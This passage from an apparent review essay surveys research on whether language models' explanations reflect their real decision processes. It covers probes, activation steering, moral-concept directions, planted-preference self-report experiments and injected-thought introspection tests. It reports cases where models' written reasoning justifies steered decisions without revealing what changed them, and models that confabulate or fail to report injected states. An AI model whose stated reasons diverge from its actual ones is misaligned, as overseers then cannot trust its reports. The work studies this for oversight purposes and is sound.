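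Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods to study how two reasoning models decide whether to use a software tool. Before a model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict its decision with a score above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering, while an unrelated vector reversed none.

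The written reasoning often justified the reversed decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote, which could have affected the reasoning directly, so this doesn't quite prove that the decision came before the reasoning. But nothing in the reasoning indicated what had changed the decision.

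A probe can also detect what a model is about to write rather than what it has decided. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name, even if the name is a candidate the model will later reject.

### Moral concepts in fourteen models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. These five concepts come from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of people's moral concerns. For each concept, they collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios, along with a comparison set about ordinary social norms. They used these to compute a direction for each concept at every layer of each model.

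They checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. All five concepts were detectable in all seven base models, which had learned only to predict text. Later training strengthened some of the concepts and weakened others, but did not create them.

Yu, Yi and colleagues call the concepts highly separable, which seems overstated. The median base model ranked a post relevant to authority, the easiest concept to detect, above a comparison post about 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure for loyalty was 56%. Both figures come from the layers with the greatest separation.

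To look for finer detail, they used sparse autoencoders, programs that re-express activations as a combination of many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one Llama model, care split into separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. The features that best matched the moral concepts peaked around layers 15 to 19 in the Llama models, in both early and late layers in a small Qwen model, and in the final layers of a larger one.

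Steering along a concept's direction changed how strongly the models agreed with statements on a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concept, agreement rose and fell almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering with only the ten best-matching sparse features had a stronger effect than steering with the full direction in 17 of 20 comparisons. Steering also changed answers about political ideology, in line with the known link between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues consider this a sign of shared structure, but it also means that steering towards "authority" changes more than one reason at a time.

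These results show that the concepts can affect a model's answers. The experiment measured questionnaire ratings and included no written explanations, so it can't show whether a model that says "I judged this wrong because it was cruel" is reporting its reason correctly.

### Finding the categories one looks for

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) looked for a different distinction in three models that Yu, Yi and colleagues had also studied. Some questions asked whether an action was acceptable given a social rule, and others whether it was acceptable given its effects. Shi found one direction for the type of question and a nearly independent one for whether the action was acceptable. Steering along the first direction changed the models' judgments about twice as much as steering along random directions did.

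The probe for question type classified every question correctly when the questions followed the original templates. On 32 questions with new wording, it was right 59% of the time, which guessing could easily match. A simple program that looked for telltale words scored 75%. Shi therefore claims only that the models distinguish two ways of asking a question, not that they reason in two ways.

The same doubt applies to many moral probes. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that moral content can be detected from the first layer of one model, where the activations can reflect little more than the words themselves. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) swaps the phrases that frame moral and neutral content to test whether a supposed moral feature follows the content or those phrases.

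Researchers can compute a direction for each item on any list of moral concepts, because any two sets of texts have different average activations. Good performance on new material shows that a category is useful for describing the model, but the model may sort cases in some other way that nobody has labelled. Sparse autoencoders partly address this problem because they find features without such a list. However, Yu, Yi and colleagues then selected the features closest to their five directions, so their selection still depended on a list.

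### Comparing activations with written moral reasoning

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing explanations. They asked GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge 1,200 moral scenarios in four written steps. Another language model divided 100 points for each step among five ethical theories: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement. The highest-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in fewer than a fifth of the responses.

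Huang and colleagues then trained probes on the two models with public weights, using activations from the end of each written step to predict how the points were divided. The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama and 17 of 81 in Qwen. Compared with a baseline that used only the step number, prediction error was 22% lower in Llama and 17% lower in Qwen. In Llama, 26 layers did almost as well as the best one, so these layers are not special sites of moral thought.

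The probes cannot show whether the written reasoning was faithful, because their labels came from that reasoning. If a model has just written a sentence about duty, its activations will probably contain information about duty even if duty did not influence the verdict. Huang and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score, but it measures whether the text justifies each switch between theories. A stronger test would use the activations to predict which considerations affect the verdict, remove those considerations to confirm the prediction, and then compare the result with what the model wrote.

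The steering results were inconsistent. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory. Steering increased this advantage in Qwen from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points, but in Llama it turned a 1.3-point advantage into a 0.2-point disadvantage. Only the steered models ran in compressed form, which may have caused some of the change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that steering improves moral reasoning.

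In a test that required less computation, adding the vector to stored activations had the greatest estimated effect on switching at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, far from the layers where the probes worked best. The layer where a moral concept is easiest to detect may therefore be a poor place to change it.

### Planting weights and asking for them

With moral verdicts, nobody knows the true reasons in advance, so there is no answer key for an explanation. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created one by planting the reasons themselves. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Every option had five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher total:

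score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes, put on a common scale, and w₁ to w₅ are their weights. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights each model had learned from its choices between new options. In separate conversations that did not include those choices, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The model could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because a character such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

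The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Weights and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, reported by the original models without planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, reported by the models that had learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
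| The same, after practice at reporting other planted weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' ordinary weights for new characters, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

To give the models practice, Plunkett and colleagues showed them correct reports for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The improvement carried over to new characters and new kinds of choices, where the models relied on preferences they already had. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

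As a rough guide, if the distributions are bell-shaped and centred on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean getting the direction of a reason right about two-thirds of the time, and 0.74 about three-quarters. Both are much better than guessing. Even at the higher correlation, though, a nurse would be given the wrong direction for about one reason in four and would have little use for the explanation. Mistakes would be rarer for large weights than for small ones.

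Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models' reports came from introspection. Training a model to choose like Macbeth might also teach it, separately, to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly. Its report would then be accurate without coming from the process that made the choice.

### When a report shares a cause with the decision

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence of such a connection by repeating the experiment on models whose activations they could examine. Partway through its training, Qwen3-32B made choices that matched the planted weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, its choices matched the weights somewhat better (0.92), but its reports matched its choices far better (0.83), even though nobody had trained it to report. Two versions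 of one model can therefore make similar decisions while only one explains them accurately. The 4B and 8B models also learned to choose well, but their reports tended to be the opposite of what they did, and Atkinson and colleagues could not explain why.

Atkinson and colleagues removed, layer by layer, the small sets of weights that training had added, and found that the accurate version stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. They suspect that the model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available early enough for existing language machinery to use. An experiment with Qwen3-14B supports this. The model could not report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but it improved markedly when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

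They then compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair had learned to choose for the same character, but only one reported its weights accurately. For every model, they estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to decisions and to reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Decisions also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

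To confirm that the overlap mattered, Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the parts most important for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model's report of its reasons can share a cause with its decisions. Researchers can run the test without knowing the report's content.

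The test can't yet certify an individual explanation, because the similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlap. Some accurate models scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may be correct confabulators, which report the right weights through a process unconnected with their decisions. If such a model's preferences later changed, its reports might not change with them.

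### Noticing an injected thought

The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations could come from shared beliefs rather than self-examination. Other researchers test self-examination by putting a known state into the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then sometimes added a vector for a concept. When Lindsey injected the concept "all caps", Claude Opus 4.1 reported noticing a thought about loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength.

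Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through an internal process, not through the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just producing a word that the injection made more likely. Lindsey did not directly demonstrate that this last condition was met.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives evidence from Gemma3-27B that an injection does not just make the model more inclined to say yes. With the standard prompt, the model never reported an injection when there was none. For 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, it also detected pushes in both directions between the two concepts, which could not happen if detection depended on a single "yes" direction. The study traced detection to features in earlier layers that respond to a disturbance and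 switch off later features that produce a default "no".

Refusal training seems to hide some of this ability. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) similarly found that a Qwen model usually denied that anything had been injected, even though its middle layers showed signs of detecting the injection. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with few extra false alarms.

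In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a more serious objection, that models may notice only that something is odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections, and could not reliably tell the prompts from real injections even when "manipulated text" was an available answer. Singh and colleagues conclude only that these experiments haven't established introspection, not that models lack it.

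Passing their test would show little about a model's ability to explain a moral verdict. A detector of unusual states need not respond to a patient's refusal, which is an ordinary part of the case. Researchers can also detect influences that models don't report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain state changed models' behaviour and remained detectable in their activations, but asking the models about it produced almost no more reports than the control trials did.

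### From planted weights to moral values

Practice also helped Plunkett and colleagues' models report ordinary preferences, which nobody had planted, but this is weaker evidence of self-examination. The planted weights were random, so a model couldn't guess them. Common sense, however, can guide both a model's choice of cereal for Jean Valjean and its report of that choice, so the two may agree without any self-examination. The practice might have helped partly by teaching the models how to express common sense as numbers. Moral values have the same problem, since models have read many discussions of why promises and suffering matter.

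The questions also named all five attributes, so the model only had to supply the numbers. In an ordinary request for moral advice, someone would first have to think to ask about the user's opinion or the order of a list. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to report whether they used a piece of information, such as a suggested answer. A classifier could identify influenced answers with a score of 0.78 without the model's statement and 0.87 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Training helped less with kinds of information the model had not practised on, and helped little with notes hidden in its instructions.

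A fixed weight is also too simple for many moral reasons. Duress, for example, can cancel a promise. Researchers could train a model on example choices that follow this rule, then ask it to explain its choice in a case where duress cancelled the promise. As with Macbeth's condos, they would know the correct answer, so they could check whether the model described the promise as cancelled or merely outweighed.
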